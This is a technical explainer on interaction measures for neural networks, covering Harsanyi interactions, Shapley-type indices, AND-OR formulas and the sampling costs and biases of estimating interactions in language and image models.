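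The group's technical note on interactions of different orders describes the algorithm for T as a way to approximate the sum of absolute effects. This is somewhat misleading, since better sampling would bring the estimate closer to 3, not to 5. Zhang and colleagues compared the two quantities on groups of up to four words, for which they could calculate every effect, and found a roughly positive correlation. That makes T usable for ranking small groups, but it is weaker support for ranking larger ones, where many more effects compete for the same coalitions.

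The best partition is also not necessarily the most natural grouping. Xu and colleagues look for groups whose separate outputs add up to the network's prediction. They minimize the squared difference between the output and this sum, plus a penalty for each pair of variables that share a group. With a small penalty, their criterion divides the toy network into {1,2,3} and {4}, because the two groups' outputs, 1 and 1, add up exactly to the network's output of 2. Their method groups variables that depend on each other, whereas B_max depends on which mergers raise the score. The partition behind B_max therefore separates variable 3 from variables 1 and 2, although it interacts with them, because its influence is harmful.

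### Finding the best and worst partition

The number of partitions grows extremely fast with the number of variables, reaching 115,975 for ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider only groups of consecutive words in a sentence, and divide them only into coalitions of consecutive words. Partitioning a group of m words then takes m − 1 yes-or-no decisions, one for each pair of neighbours, about whether the two words belong to the same coalition. Ten words have 2⁹ = 512 such partitions.

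The restriction is based on an earlier finding by Jianbo Chen and others that distant words interact much less than neighbouring ones. In the interaction-tree paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a related assumption on movie-review sentences. At each of the first five steps of building a tree, they checked whether any pair of non-neighbouring word groups interacted more strongly than the strongest neighbouring pair. This happened in at most 3 per cent of cases for BERT, a language model from Google, and in 6 to 19 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. The assumption is therefore reasonable for some networks but rather rough for others. The check covers only the strongest interaction at each step, so it doesn't show that interactions between distant words are small in total.

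When distant words interact, the restriction can hide the effect completely. If the output is x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, then words 1 and 3 interact strongly, but only when word 2 is absent. Any consecutive coalition that contains both must also contain word 2, so every allowed partition has a total of 0, and T is also 0. If all partitions are allowed, the partition {1,3}, {2} has a total of 1.

The algorithm replaces the yes-or-no decisions by probabilities. Each pair of neighbours has a joining probability pᵢ, the chance that words i and i + 1 belong to the same coalition. The search for the best partition repeats four steps:

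1. Draw a partition by tossing a weighted coin for each pair of neighbours, with probability pᵢ of joining them. (Statisticians call this Bernoulli sampling.) For six words and the draws join, join, separate, separate, join, the coalitions are {1,2,3}, {4} and {5,6}.
2. Estimate the Shapley value of each coalition from random contexts. For every number of present players, this is the average output with the coalition present minus the average output with it absent. The algorithm does this word by word, so it would count a three-word coalition three times. Each word therefore has a weight of one over the size of its coalition, which is 1/3 for words 1 to 3 in the example, 1 for word 4 and 1/2 for words 5 and 6.
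3. For each pair of neighbours, compare the average total over the partitions that join them with the average over those that separate them. The difference is the gradient, the rate at which the expected total changes with pᵢ.
4. Move each pᵢ a little in the direction of its gradient.

A second search moves the probabilities the other way to find the worst partition, and T is the difference between the two results.

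In the toy network, p₁ is the probability of joining variables 1 and 2, and p₂ that of joining 2 and 3. The total is 3 if only the first pair joins, 1 if both do, and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is

3·p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂ = p₁(3 − 2p₂)

If both probabilities start at 1/2, the expected total is 1. The gradient is 3 − 2p₂ = 2 for p₁ and −2p₁ = −1 for p₂, so p₁ rises to 1 and p₂ falls to 0. This gives the partition {1,2}, {3} and a total of 3. In the second search, p₁ falls to 0. The total is then 0 for any value of p₂, so p₂ stays at whatever value it has reached. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their tests. The joining probability for two added terms didn't settle because joining them made no difference.

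The optimum stays the same when the search uses probabilities, because an average of totals can't exceed the highest total, and it equals that total when the probabilities are set to 0 or 1 to select the best partition. But updating the probabilities in small steps can miss this optimum. Suppose three words have a total of 0 when separate, −1 when either pair of neighbours joins, and 1 when all three join. If both probabilities start below 1/3, the updates push them down to 0, which leaves the words separate instead of joining all three.

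### What the calculation costs

Calculating the interaction exactly from its definition requires going through 2^(m−1) partitions with up to m coalitions each. Every coalition needs a Shapley value in a game of n − m + 1 players, which has 2^(n−m+1) possible sets of players. Multiplying these gives 2ⁿ·m steps, or about eight million for a group of eight words in a 20-word sentence, and the number doubles with each extra word in the sentence.

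The sampling algorithm needs on the order of K₁·K₂·K₃·n·m steps, where K₁ is the number of updates to the probabilities, K₂ the number of partitions drawn for each update, and K₃ the number of contexts drawn for each count of present players. The factor n comes from going through these counts, and m from going through the words of the group. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the sentence instead of exponentially. For short sentences, this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of steps. With 100 updates and only ten draws each for K₂ and K₃, the example of eight words out of 20 takes 1.6 million steps.

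Dynamic programming is a simpler way to find the two partitions. The Shapley value of a coalition depends on its own words and on those outside A, but not on how the rest of A is divided. If A has eight words, it has only 36 consecutive coalitions. Given their values, the method finds the best and worst partitions exactly by working from left to right and storing the best and worst totals so far. Long sentences still require sampled contexts because there are too many sets of outside words to go through, but the joining probabilities and their updates are no longer needed.

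### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true interactions inside a trained language model, so Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on formulas whose structure they had chosen themselves. They built three sets of 10,000 formulas with inputs of 0 or 1:

- The addition-multiplication formulas are sums of single variables and products, such as x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅ + x₆ + x₇.
- The AND-OR formulas link single variables and AND groups with OR, for example "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃, or both x₄ and x₅".
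- The exponential formulas are sums that contain powers, such as x₁ to the power of x₂.

For each formula, they chose a run of consecutive variables and searched for the partition with the highest total. Variables in a product or an AND should end up in the same coalition, and variables linked by OR in different ones. Accuracy is the share of operations grouped correctly by this rule. They compared the algorithm with three simpler methods. One formed coalitions at random, another merged variables whose Shapley interaction index was positive, and the third did the same with scores from masking parts of the input.

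| Method | Addition-multiplication | AND-OR | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition learning | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Pairwise Shapley interaction | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Scores from masking | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Random coalitions | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method was more accurate than the others, but it beat the pairwise index on only one of the three sets, by 0.003. The results show that the search works on these formulas, but they give hardly any reason to prefer a measure for groups over one for pairs.

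The formulas are too easy a test to distinguish the two. In all of them, a given pair of variables either helps in every context where it has an effect or harms in every such context, so the average over contexts has the right sign. The third set adds little to the first because, for inputs of 0 and 1, x₁ to the power of x₂ equals 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂ (taking 0⁰ as 1), where the only interaction comes from the product x₁x₂.

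The toy network would be a harder case with −6 in place of −2, because the average I(1,2) would then be 0 and the pairwise method wouldn't merge variables 1 and 2. The partition {1,2}, {3} would still have the highest total, 3, and the full group would have the lowest, −3. T would be 6, and the partition search would still find the pair.

The tests also cover only half of T, since they look for the highest total and never for the lowest.

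Another test in the interaction-tree paper separates the methods far more clearly. Zhang and colleagues used 2,048 logical formulas with 11 variables. Half of them join AND groups by OR, and the other half join OR groups by AND. The task was to recover the groups by repeatedly merging neighbours into a tree. The method based on B found 97 per cent of the groups in the first half and 99 per cent in the second. Merging the neighbours with the largest pairwise index found 99.8 per cent in the first half and none in the second. In the second half, members of the same OR group make each other redundant, so their index is negative. Variables from different groups have a positive index because every group must be true for the formula to be true. Choosing the largest index therefore merges the wrong neighbours every time.

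Using the absolute value of the pairwise index instead recovered 61 per cent in both halves, compared with about 28 per cent for random trees. The group-based method still did considerably better, but B may not account for all of this advantage. The method's tree-building rule also divides each interaction by the strength of the neighbouring interactions and of the words' own contributions, an adjustment the pairwise methods lacked.

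### Accuracy and stability on real networks

For trained networks, the only available check is to compare the sampled T with the exact one. Zhang and colleagues did this for five language networks, including BERT and an LSTM, each trained on two tasks, telling positive from negative movie reviews and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The exact calculation takes so much computation that they could use only sentences of fewer than 12 words. They judged the estimates accurate enough after 100 rounds of updates. The approximation is needed for longer sentences, but it hasn't been checked on them, and they have more partitions in which the search can get stuck.

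They also repeated the calculation with different random draws and measured instability as the average difference between two runs divided by the average size of T. Instability was below 0.1 for all networks and both tasks with more than 1,000 samples, although they call the metric stable enough only above 2,000 samples. At 0.1, two runs typically differ by a tenth of the value, which is precise enough to tell strong groups from weak ones but not to rank groups of similar strength. Low instability also doesn't guarantee a correct result, since a search that always stops at the same inferior partition would also be stable.

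The sampled values of B behaved similarly in the interaction-tree paper. On sentences of up to ten words, Zhang and colleagues found the values accurate enough with more than 1,000 samples. Errors and instability were much larger for BERT than for the other networks, and they attribute this to BERT's more complex interactions. The 2020 paper on T also looked for word groups in BERT, and found coalitions that often matched noun phrases and short clauses.

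## Interactions that belong to one exact set of variables

The Harsanyi interaction gives every set S of variables its own number, U(S), which is the effect that appears only when all variables in S are present, after subtracting the effects of all smaller sets inside S. It therefore shows which exact set of variables produces an effect. The multi-order and multivariate interactions do not show this, because the first averages the effects of a pair over many contexts and the second adds up all the joint effects within a group.

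John Harsanyi introduced this quantity to game theory in 1963 as the "dividend", and mathematicians call it the Möbius transform of v. Zhang's group began applying it to neural networks in 2021, and has since used it to claim that a few dozen symbolic patterns can explain a trained network's output on a given input.

### Subtracting the smaller sets

The calculation starts with the smallest sets. U(∅) is v(∅), the output with everything masked. Each larger set gets whatever its subsets leave unexplained:

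U(S) = v(S) − Σ U(T), summed over all T ⊂ S other than S itself

Replacing each U(T) by its own formula gives a sum of outputs with alternating signs, a pattern known as inclusion and exclusion:

U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

In the toy network v = 3·x₁x₂ − 2·x₁x₂x₃ + x₄, the output is 3 when only variables 1 and 2 are present and 0 when only one of them is, so U({1,2}) = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. Adding variable 3 gives U({1,2,3}) = 1 − (3 + 0 + 0) + (0 + 0 + 0) − 0 = −2. Variable 4 alone has U({4}) = 1. The other 13 sets have an effect of 0. The three non-zero effects match the coefficients in the formula for v because any function of variables that are either present or masked can be written as a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way, and the Harsanyi interactions are the weights.

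The effects add up to the output on every masked input, not just on the complete one:

v(S) = Σ U(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

If only variable 3 is masked, for example, the sets {1,2} and {4} are still complete, and 3 + 1 = 4 is v({1,2,4}). Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove the equation from the alternating formula in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. When the right-hand side is written out, the output v(L) of a smaller set L occurs once for every set that contains L and is contained in S, with a sign that depends on the size of that set. If S has two more variables than L, the signs add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The signs also cancel for every other smaller set, so only v(S) remains.

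### How the other measures follow from U

Each of the four outputs in Δv(i,j,S) is a sum of Harsanyi interactions. The largest, v(S ∪ {i,j}), includes every set drawn from i, j and S. Subtracting v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}) removes the sets that lack i or j. This removes sets that lack both twice, and adding v(S) corrects for that. Only the sets that contain both i and j are left:

Δv(i,j,S) = Σ U(T ∪ {i,j}), summed over all T ⊆ S

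For variables 1 and 2 in the context {3}, this is 3 − 2 = 1.

The multi-order interaction averages Δv over all contexts of m variables. A set T of t other variables counts only in contexts that contain all of T. A random context of m variables, drawn from the n − 2 outside the pair, does so with probability C(m,t)/C(n−2,t). Therefore

I^(m)(i,j) = Σ U(T ∪ {i,j}) · C(m,t)/C(n−2,t), summed over all T without i and j

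In the toy network, the effect of {1,2,3} counts toward the interaction of the pair (1, 2) with probability m/2, so I^(m)(1,2) = 3 − 2·m/2. This gives 3, 2 and 1 for m = 0, 1 and 2, as before.

Averaging over all context orders turns the probability into 1/(t + 1). Random orderings show why. If i and j enter as a single player, they complete the set T ∪ {i,j} only if they arrive after all t members of T, and each of these t + 1 players is equally likely to be last. The Shapley interaction index is therefore

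I(i,j) = Σ U(T ∪ {i,j}) / (t + 1)

a relation that Deng and colleagues also give. For variables 1 and 2 it is 3 − 2/2 = 2, and for variables 1 and 3 it is −2/2 = −1.

The same argument works for the multivariate interaction. B([A]) sums the effects of all sets that contain at least two members of A, dividing each effect by one plus the number of variables in the set that are outside A. For A = {1,2,3}, both effects count in full, so B is 3 − 2 = 1. For A = {1,2}, the effect of {1,2,3} counts half, so B is 3 − 2/2 = 2.

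### Two meanings of "order"

Papers on Harsanyi interactions also use the word "order", but they mean the number of variables in S (the set order), not the context order m. For example, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) describes how the set orders of a network's interactions change during training.

The toy network has one effect each of set orders 1, 2 and 3. For the pair (1, 2), the set {1,2} contributes its full effect of 3 at every context order. The set {1,2,3} contributes nothing at context order 0, half its effect at context order 1 and all of it at context order 2.

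I^(m) mixes the effects of all set orders from 2 to m + 2. At context order 0, it equals U({i,j}). At the highest context order, it is the unweighted sum of all effects that involve i and j, whatever their set order, so a large value there doesn't show that the interaction involves many variables. However, an effect of set order s cannot influence I^(m) at context orders below s − 2.

### Spreading large effects over pairs

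A complete list of Harsanyi interactions has 2ⁿ entries. An index limited to single variables and pairs is much shorter, but it must handle the effects of larger sets in some way. The Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens, the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, and the index from *Faith-Shap* each handle these effects differently.

| Index | What it preserves | Share of U(S) for each pair in a set of s variables | Share for s = 3 |
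|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | The Shapley values of single variables | 1/(s − 1) | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | The effect of each variable alone, and the total output | 2/(s(s − 1)) | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | The closest fit to the outputs on all masked inputs, and the total output | 6/(s(s + 1)) | 1/2 |

Faith-Shap also changes the scores of single variables. Each member of a set of three receives −1/6 of the set's effect. The three variables therefore receive −1/2 of the effect in total and the three pairs receive 3/2, which add up to the whole effect. In the toy network, the scores are 2 for the pair (1, 2), −1 for each of the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3), 1/3 for each of variables 1 to 3, and 1 for variable 4. They add up to 2, the full output.

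Faith-Shap finds the "closest fit" by weighted regression. It approximates v(S) by adding the scores of all single variables and pairs in S, and chooses the scores that minimize the weighted squared error while matching v exactly on the complete input and the fully masked input. In the toy network, this approximation is off by 1/3 when one or two of variables 1 to 3 are present. The same sum with Shapley–Taylor scores is exact when one of them is present and off by 2/3 when two are. Both approximations are exact when all three are present.

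These differences matter even for simple functions. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three variables are present, as in a majority vote. The Harsanyi interactions are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is then 1 − 2/2 = 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this unexpected for a function that depends entirely on interaction, and their own index gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap's formula also gives each pair 0, and it assigns 1/3 to each variable separately.

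*Faith-Shap* includes an example that counts against the Shapley–Taylor index. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair takes away 0.2 through friction. With all eleven, the gains and losses cancel. The Shapley–Taylor index is 0 for every person and every pair, because a person alone achieves nothing and the total is 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the true values of 1 and −0.2.

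### Why axioms do not settle the choice

Linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency determine the Shapley value completely, but they don't determine an index for pairs. By linearity, it is enough to decide how to divide a single product term with a coefficient of 1 and s variables. The dummy axiom excludes all other variables. By symmetry, every variable in the term gets the same share a, and every pair gets the same share b. Efficiency then requires

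s·a + b·s(s − 1)/2 = 1

With single variables only, there is no b and a must be 1/s, which gives the Shapley value. With pairs, there is one equation for two unknowns, so the solution is not unique. For three variables, both a = 0, b = 1/3 and a = −1/6, b = 1/2 satisfy the equation.

Each index therefore needs a further condition. Grabisch and Roubens give up efficiency and use their recursive axiom. Dhamdhere and colleagues require that the effects of larger sets never be assigned to sets below the maximum size. Faith-Shap requires the best fit. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, consider this the principled choice when fidelity to the model matters. These conditions are reasonable for different purposes, and we can't rank them on mathematical grounds alone.

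If the maximum size is raised to n, no larger interactions remain to be spread over smaller sets, and both the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap become the Harsanyi interactions. The disadvantage is that the list of interactions is long, and there is no general shortcut for calculating them. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) shows that even the Shapley–Taylor index is intractable for general networks of tensors (multi-dimensional tables), though it becomes much easier to calculate when the outputs have a simple chain-like structure.

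### Adding OR terms

Harsanyi interactions describe AND relationships, since an effect occurs only when all variables in its set are present. They can also describe OR relationships, but only with many terms. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes the sky if any of several patches is blue. With ten such patches, describing the OR relationship takes 1,023 AND terms, one for every non-empty set of patches. The effect is 1 for sets with an odd number of patches and −1 for sets with an even number.

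Zhang's group therefore uses a model with two kinds of terms. An AND term adds its weight to the output if all variables in its set are present, and an OR term does so if at least one is present. A single OR term describes the sky. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), a technical note by Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang, splits v into v_and, which it explains with AND terms, and v_or, which it explains with OR terms. The weights of the AND terms are the Harsanyi interactions of v_and. The weights of the OR terms come from the same calculation on v_or, with the roles of present and masked variables exchanged.

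Any split of v reproduces every output exactly, so something else has to select one. The group chooses the split with the smallest sum of absolute weights, a standard way to push most weights to zero. In the latest version, the formula h only has to match the network within a tolerance ε:

minimize Σ |weight of each AND and OR term|, subject to |h(S) − v(S)| ≤ ε for every S

In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) illustrate the freedom in the split between AND and OR terms with the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ OR x₅). It has three AND terms and one OR term. But x₄ OR x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅, so the function can also be written with six AND terms. The four-term version scores better on the objective because its absolute weights add up to 4 instead of 6.

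Minimizing the sum of absolute weights doesn't always single out one formula. The majority vote among three variables equals the sum of the three AND pairs minus twice the AND triple. It also equals the sum of the three OR pairs minus twice the OR triple. Both formulas have four terms and absolute weights that add up to 5, the smallest sum possible for an exact formula, but they have no terms in common.

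Such ambiguity also seems to arise in practice. Chen and colleagues fitted the model twice to the same BERT network and the same sentence from a dataset of movie reviews, starting from different initial values, and kept the 100 strongest interactions each time. The two sets overlapped by only 21 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to separate local minima, but the objective is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. The two results must therefore be ties or near-ties, or come from searches that stopped early. Either way, a single fit isn't enough to establish which terms belong to a network. To address this, Chen and colleagues look for interactions that several networks trained for the same task share.

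### How short the formulas are

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far that short formulas are enough. It reports AND-OR models fitted to four image classifiers, a series of language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, a network that classifies objects from points in three-dimensional space.

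Each input had ten variables, or nine for PointNet. For an image, these were the ten most active blocks of a 5 × 5 grid in an early layer of the network, and the other 15 blocks stayed visible. For a text, they were hand-picked words or phrases, and v was the log odds of the next token (piece of text) that the model predicted. For PointNet, they were parts of a motorbike, such as the seat and the front wheel.

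With an AND term and an OR term for every set, there were 2,048 possible terms for ten variables and 1,024 for nine. On average, only 10.2 to 79.1 of them were salient, depending on the network. The tolerance ε was 2 per cent of the average change in output between the fully masked and the complete input. The number of salient terms didn't change much with model size.

Zhang and colleagues then built a formula from the 100 strongest terms and a constant, and compared it with the network on all masked inputs. The formula explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, so its typical error was about 5 per cent of their usual spread. The many weak terms therefore add little, even when combined.

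Earlier papers found similar numbers with slightly different methods. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) counted about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks for tables, images and point clouds. Ren and colleagues counted 29 to 51 on average, out of 1,024 possible AND terms, in three language models.

These results are not true by definition. A table of 1,024 random outputs also has an exact AND-OR formula, but 100 terms would leave much of its variation unexplained. However, a network that just added up ten separate contributions would need only ten terms. A high R² therefore shows that the outputs have a simple structure, but not how much of that structure comes from interactions.

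### Conditions for a short formula

Zhang and colleagues also try to explain why the formulas are short. Their argument uses the average output over all masked inputs with exactly k variables present, and places two conditions on it:

- Monotonicity. The average output rises as k increases, so the network becomes more confident as it gets more of the input.
- Smoothness. The rise from k to k + 1 differs from the next rise by at most C/n, where C is a constant.

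They then bound the number of salient terms, those with an absolute weight above ε, by M/(ηε). This number can't exceed the sum of all absolute weights divided by ε. To estimate that sum, one first adds up the weights of all terms of the same order, letting positive and negative weights cancel. η is the fraction of the absolute weight that remains after this cancellation, so η = 1 means that nothing cancels. M is the smallest total that can remain while the formula still reproduces the average outputs within ε. The bound applies to a formula that attains this minimum, since one with a larger total could have more salient terms.

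Both conditions held for most inputs that Zhang and colleagues tested. They measured η rather than deriving it from the conditions. For language models, η averaged 0.376 and was above 0.1 for about 97 per cent of inputs. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and was above 0.1 for about 87 per cent.

This argument depends heavily on the measured η. Suppose we add a random number to the output on every masked input, and adjust these numbers so that they average zero for each k. The average outputs don't change, so both conditions still hold, but nearly every set now has an effect of its own. The only sign of this is a much smaller η. The conditions therefore imply a short formula only when combined with limited cancellation, which is an observed fact about these networks.

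An earlier theorem by Ren and colleagues required that there be no effects above a certain order, that monotonicity hold, and that the average output not fall too quickly as more variables were masked. For three language models, the resulting bounds averaged 184 to 293 terms, several times the actual numbers. Between 10 and 15 per cent of sentences violated monotonicity. The formulas for these sentences averaged 43 to 80 terms, compared with 29 to 51 for the other sentences, but were still short. Monotonicity is therefore not necessary for a short formula, though it seems related to the formula's length.

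Ren and colleagues also list cases with no short formula in AND terms. One is a network that judges whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones, since every variable matters in every context. Another is an output that follows a sine wave. Random noise is a more practical problem, because U(S) combines 2^|S| outputs. If the noise in each output is independent, the noise variance in U(S) is 2^|S| times as large as in a single output. For a set of ten variables, the typical error is 32 times as large. This is one reason to allow a tolerance when fitting the formula, and to be cautious about individual effects that involve many variables.

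### From a short formula to patterns in the network

A short formula that predicts a network's outputs is useful, but the network itself may not use the patterns in the formula. Li and Zhang raised this doubt about their own group's earlier work, writing that U(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the effects add up to the output.

Exact matching can't remove the doubt, because it holds for every function. Sparsity is better evidence, but the fitting procedure is designed to find a sparse formula. The analyst also selects only a small number of variables. Ten variables give 1,024 masked inputs, while all 25 blocks of the image grid would give more than 33 million. A formula for ten blocks with the other 15 always visible may miss interactions that involve those 15, and it may not stay as short with more variables.

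A different choice of terms can also give an equally short formula with a different interpretation. The toy network's output can be written as

v = x₁x₂ + 2·x₁x₂·(1 − x₃) + x₄

This has three terms, like the original, and the same value on every masked input. But in the original, variable 3 subtracts 2 when present, while here its absence adds 2. An AND-OR model has no terms for absent variables, so it can only produce the first description. The outputs are no reason to prefer that description, since a network could compute them either way.

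Li and Zhang therefore set further tests. If the interactions are meaningful patterns, the same sets of variables should be salient for different inputs of the same category and in different networks trained for the same task, and each set should consistently push the output in the same direction. In PointNet, for example, the set of light, front wheel and mid frame raised the score for "motorbike" on all five samples they show. Li and Zhang also describe failures, in which networks didn't learn transferable patterns or collapsed into simple linear models.

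Zhang and colleagues measured how well interactions transfer between inputs by building a dictionary of the 100 most frequent salient interactions in each category. They used 50 faces with eyeglasses from CelebA and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, each divided into nine named parts. On average, the dictionary covered 83.0 per cent of a face's salient interactions and 68.7 per cent of a motorbike's. A random dictionary of the same size would cover only about 10 per cent, because there are 1,024 possible terms.

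But part of this may have a simpler explanation. Nine variables form 36 pairs, so there are only 81 terms with one or two variables, counting each pair once as AND and once as OR. If a network's salient interactions mostly involve one or two variables, a dictionary of 100 can cover most of them for any category. Comparing the coverage with that of a dictionary of only small sets would show how much of it is specific to faces or motorbikes. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention testing the dictionary on inputs they hadn't used to build it, which would be a stricter test. They report that pairs of language models also share many interactions, especially those of one or two variables.

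Harsanyi interactions depend only on a network's outputs on masked inputs, so they can't reveal how its layers produce those outputs, even if the interactions transfer perfectly. Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which studies individual neurons and circuits, and suggest that interactions may be more fundamental because they transfer between models.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 paper's discussion than in its title. They write in the discussion that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned. They describe their method as projecting the network's actual patterns onto the space of interactions, and say the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

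## Measuring interactions on a real network

We can calculate the toy network's interactions exactly because sixteen outputs describe it completely. An image cut into 256 patches can be masked in 2²⁵⁶ ways, so researchers have to estimate its interactions from a sample of those maskings. The 2021 paper by Deng and colleagues is a good example because its appendix describes the full procedure.

### One measurement, step by step

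Deng and colleagues measured several image classifiers, including one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For such a network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 50 images that the network classifies correctly, each from a different category.
2. Divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives n = 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels.
3. Choose the output. Here v is the log odds of the correct class, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the network assigns to that class.
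4. Choose the baseline value. Here a masked patch gets the average pixel value over all images.
5. For each image, draw 200 pairs of patches that are at most two patches apart.
6. Choose the context orders. Here there are 13, from 0 to all 254 other patches, mostly in steps of 10 per cent of n.
7. For each pair and each order m, draw 100 random contexts of m patches. For each context, run the network four times, once for each term of Δv.
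8. Average the 100 values of Δv to estimate I^(m)(i,j).

The total is 50 × 200 × 13 × 100 × 4 = 52 million runs of the network. The lowest and highest orders each have only one possible context, so using it once instead of 100 times reduces the total to about 44 million.

Calculating the interactions exactly is infeasible. At the middle order, a single pair of variables has C(254,127) contexts, or about 10⁷⁵. Running the network on all of them would take about 10⁵⁹ years at a billion runs per second, and the image has 32,640 pairs.

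For small inputs, however, the exact calculation can take fewer network runs than sampling. Deng and colleagues also measured interactions in networks for census data with 12 columns, again using 100 random contexts per pair and order. The full table for one census record has only 4,096 outputs, enough to calculate every interaction exactly. Sampling takes 26,400 runs for the 66 pairs at a single order, unless one reuses outputs.

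Deng and colleagues chose nearby patches because interactions are usually stronger between neighbours. Only about 2,600 of the 32,640 pairs are that close, counting diagonals, so the results don't describe patches on opposite sides of a picture.

### The strength profile

To compare context orders, Deng and colleagues average the absolute interactions over all sampled images and pairs, and divide by the mean of these averages over all orders:

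J^(m) = average of |I^(m)(i,j)| / mean of this average over all orders

The toy network v = 3·x₁x₂ − 2·x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ has six pairs of input variables. Their absolute interactions add up to 3, 4 and 5 at context orders 0, 1 and 2, so the averages per pair are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83. Dividing these averages by their mean gives a strength profile of 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

The profile shows only the relative strength of interactions at each order. Doubling every interaction leaves it unchanged, and because its mean is always 1, a rise at one order lowers the values at the others.

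### Why noise makes interactions look stronger

With 100 contexts, the estimate for one pair has a typical error of σ/10, where σ is the standard deviation of Δv over contexts of that size. The strength profile takes the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over pairs, so the errors inflate the result instead of canceling as they would in an ordinary average.

Variables 1 and 2 are an extreme case when the toy network has −6 in place of −2. Their Δv values at context order 1 are 3 and −3, which average to zero, but an estimate from one random context always has an absolute value of 3. With two random draws, the absolute value still averages 1.5.

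If the errors follow a normal distribution, a pair with no interaction gets an average absolute value of 0.08σ from 100 contexts. An interaction as large as the typical error is overestimated by 17 per cent, and one twice that size by less than 1 per cent, so the bias matters mainly for weak interactions.

Deng and colleagues checked their sampling by repeating it. The average difference between two runs was less than 5 per cent of the profile when they sampled more than 100 contexts per pair, and less than 10 per cent when they sampled more than 200 pairs. The results are therefore repeatable, but this check can't detect the bias, which is about the same in every run. It would be better to divide the contexts for each pair into two halves and multiply the two estimates. The errors in the halves are independent, so the product equals the true squared interaction on average.

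The two ends of the profile have no sampling error, because each has only one context. The bias therefore raises the values at the orders in between relative to the ends, so it could hide a dip in the middle but couldn't create one.

### Choosing the output

In their study of adversarial robustness, Ren and colleagues used the same grid and the same numbers of pairs and contexts per order, but their output was the log probability, log P. Log P can't rise above 0, so it flattens out as P approaches 1, while the log odds keep rising.

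Suppose two patches each add 3 to the log odds, whatever else is visible. With few other patches visible, the log odds might start at −9, and with most of the image visible, at 0. The interaction between the two patches is then:

| Output v | Log odds start at −9 | Log odds start at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 0 |
| Log probability | −0.04 | −0.60 |
| Probability | 0.04 | −0.41 |

The patches act independently on the log odds, but seem redundant on the log probability once the network is fairly confident. The interaction changes sign when measured on the probability itself. Since confidence usually rises as more of the image becomes visible, the choice of output can change the shape of the strength profile.

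A third option is the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The log odds are the logit of the correct class minus a combined score for all other classes. Interactions are linear, so those of the log odds equal those of the logit minus those of the combined score. The logit alone leaves out the combined score, so if two patches together raised the logits of all classes equally, it would show an interaction even though the prediction stayed the same. Ren and colleagues also measured the combined score separately.

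### Choosing the patches

Larger patches hide the interactions inside them. If we merge variables 1 and 2 of the toy network into one variable y, its output becomes 3y − 2·y·x₃ + x₄. The interaction of 3 between variables 1 and 2 becomes an effect of y alone. The interaction between y and variable 3 is −2 at every context order, whereas the interaction between variables 1 and 3 was 0, −1 and −2 at successive orders. So merging two variables can turn an interaction that appears only in large contexts into one that appears in all of them.

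The same grid can also produce patches of different sizes on different datasets. A 16 × 16 grid divides a 32 × 32 picture from CIFAR-10, another dataset that Deng and colleagues used, into patches of only four pixels each. Expressing the context order as a percentage of n makes the curves easy to plot together, but the patches still aren't comparable.

### Inputs that the network never saw in training

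The most common objection to masking is that it creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with half its patches replaced by grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may be a response to the squares.

This problem depends on the context order. A 16 × 16 grid has 480 borders between neighbouring patches. When half the patches are visible, about 240 borders separate a visible patch from a masked one and can form an artificial edge. When 5 or 95 per cent are visible, only about 46 do. A difference between middle and extreme orders may therefore partly reflect how the network handles artificial edges.

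In 2020, Dylan Slack and others exploited this weakness by building classifiers that discriminated on real data but followed a harmless rule on inputs that looked artificially altered (cited in Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026, *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*). Explanation methods that rely on altered inputs could then miss the discrimination.

One reply is that interactions are meant to describe the network and not the data. Kim and Lee mention this distinction between model-faithful and data-faithful explanations. The interaction does correctly measure what the network computes on a half-grey picture, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network processes ordinary photographs.

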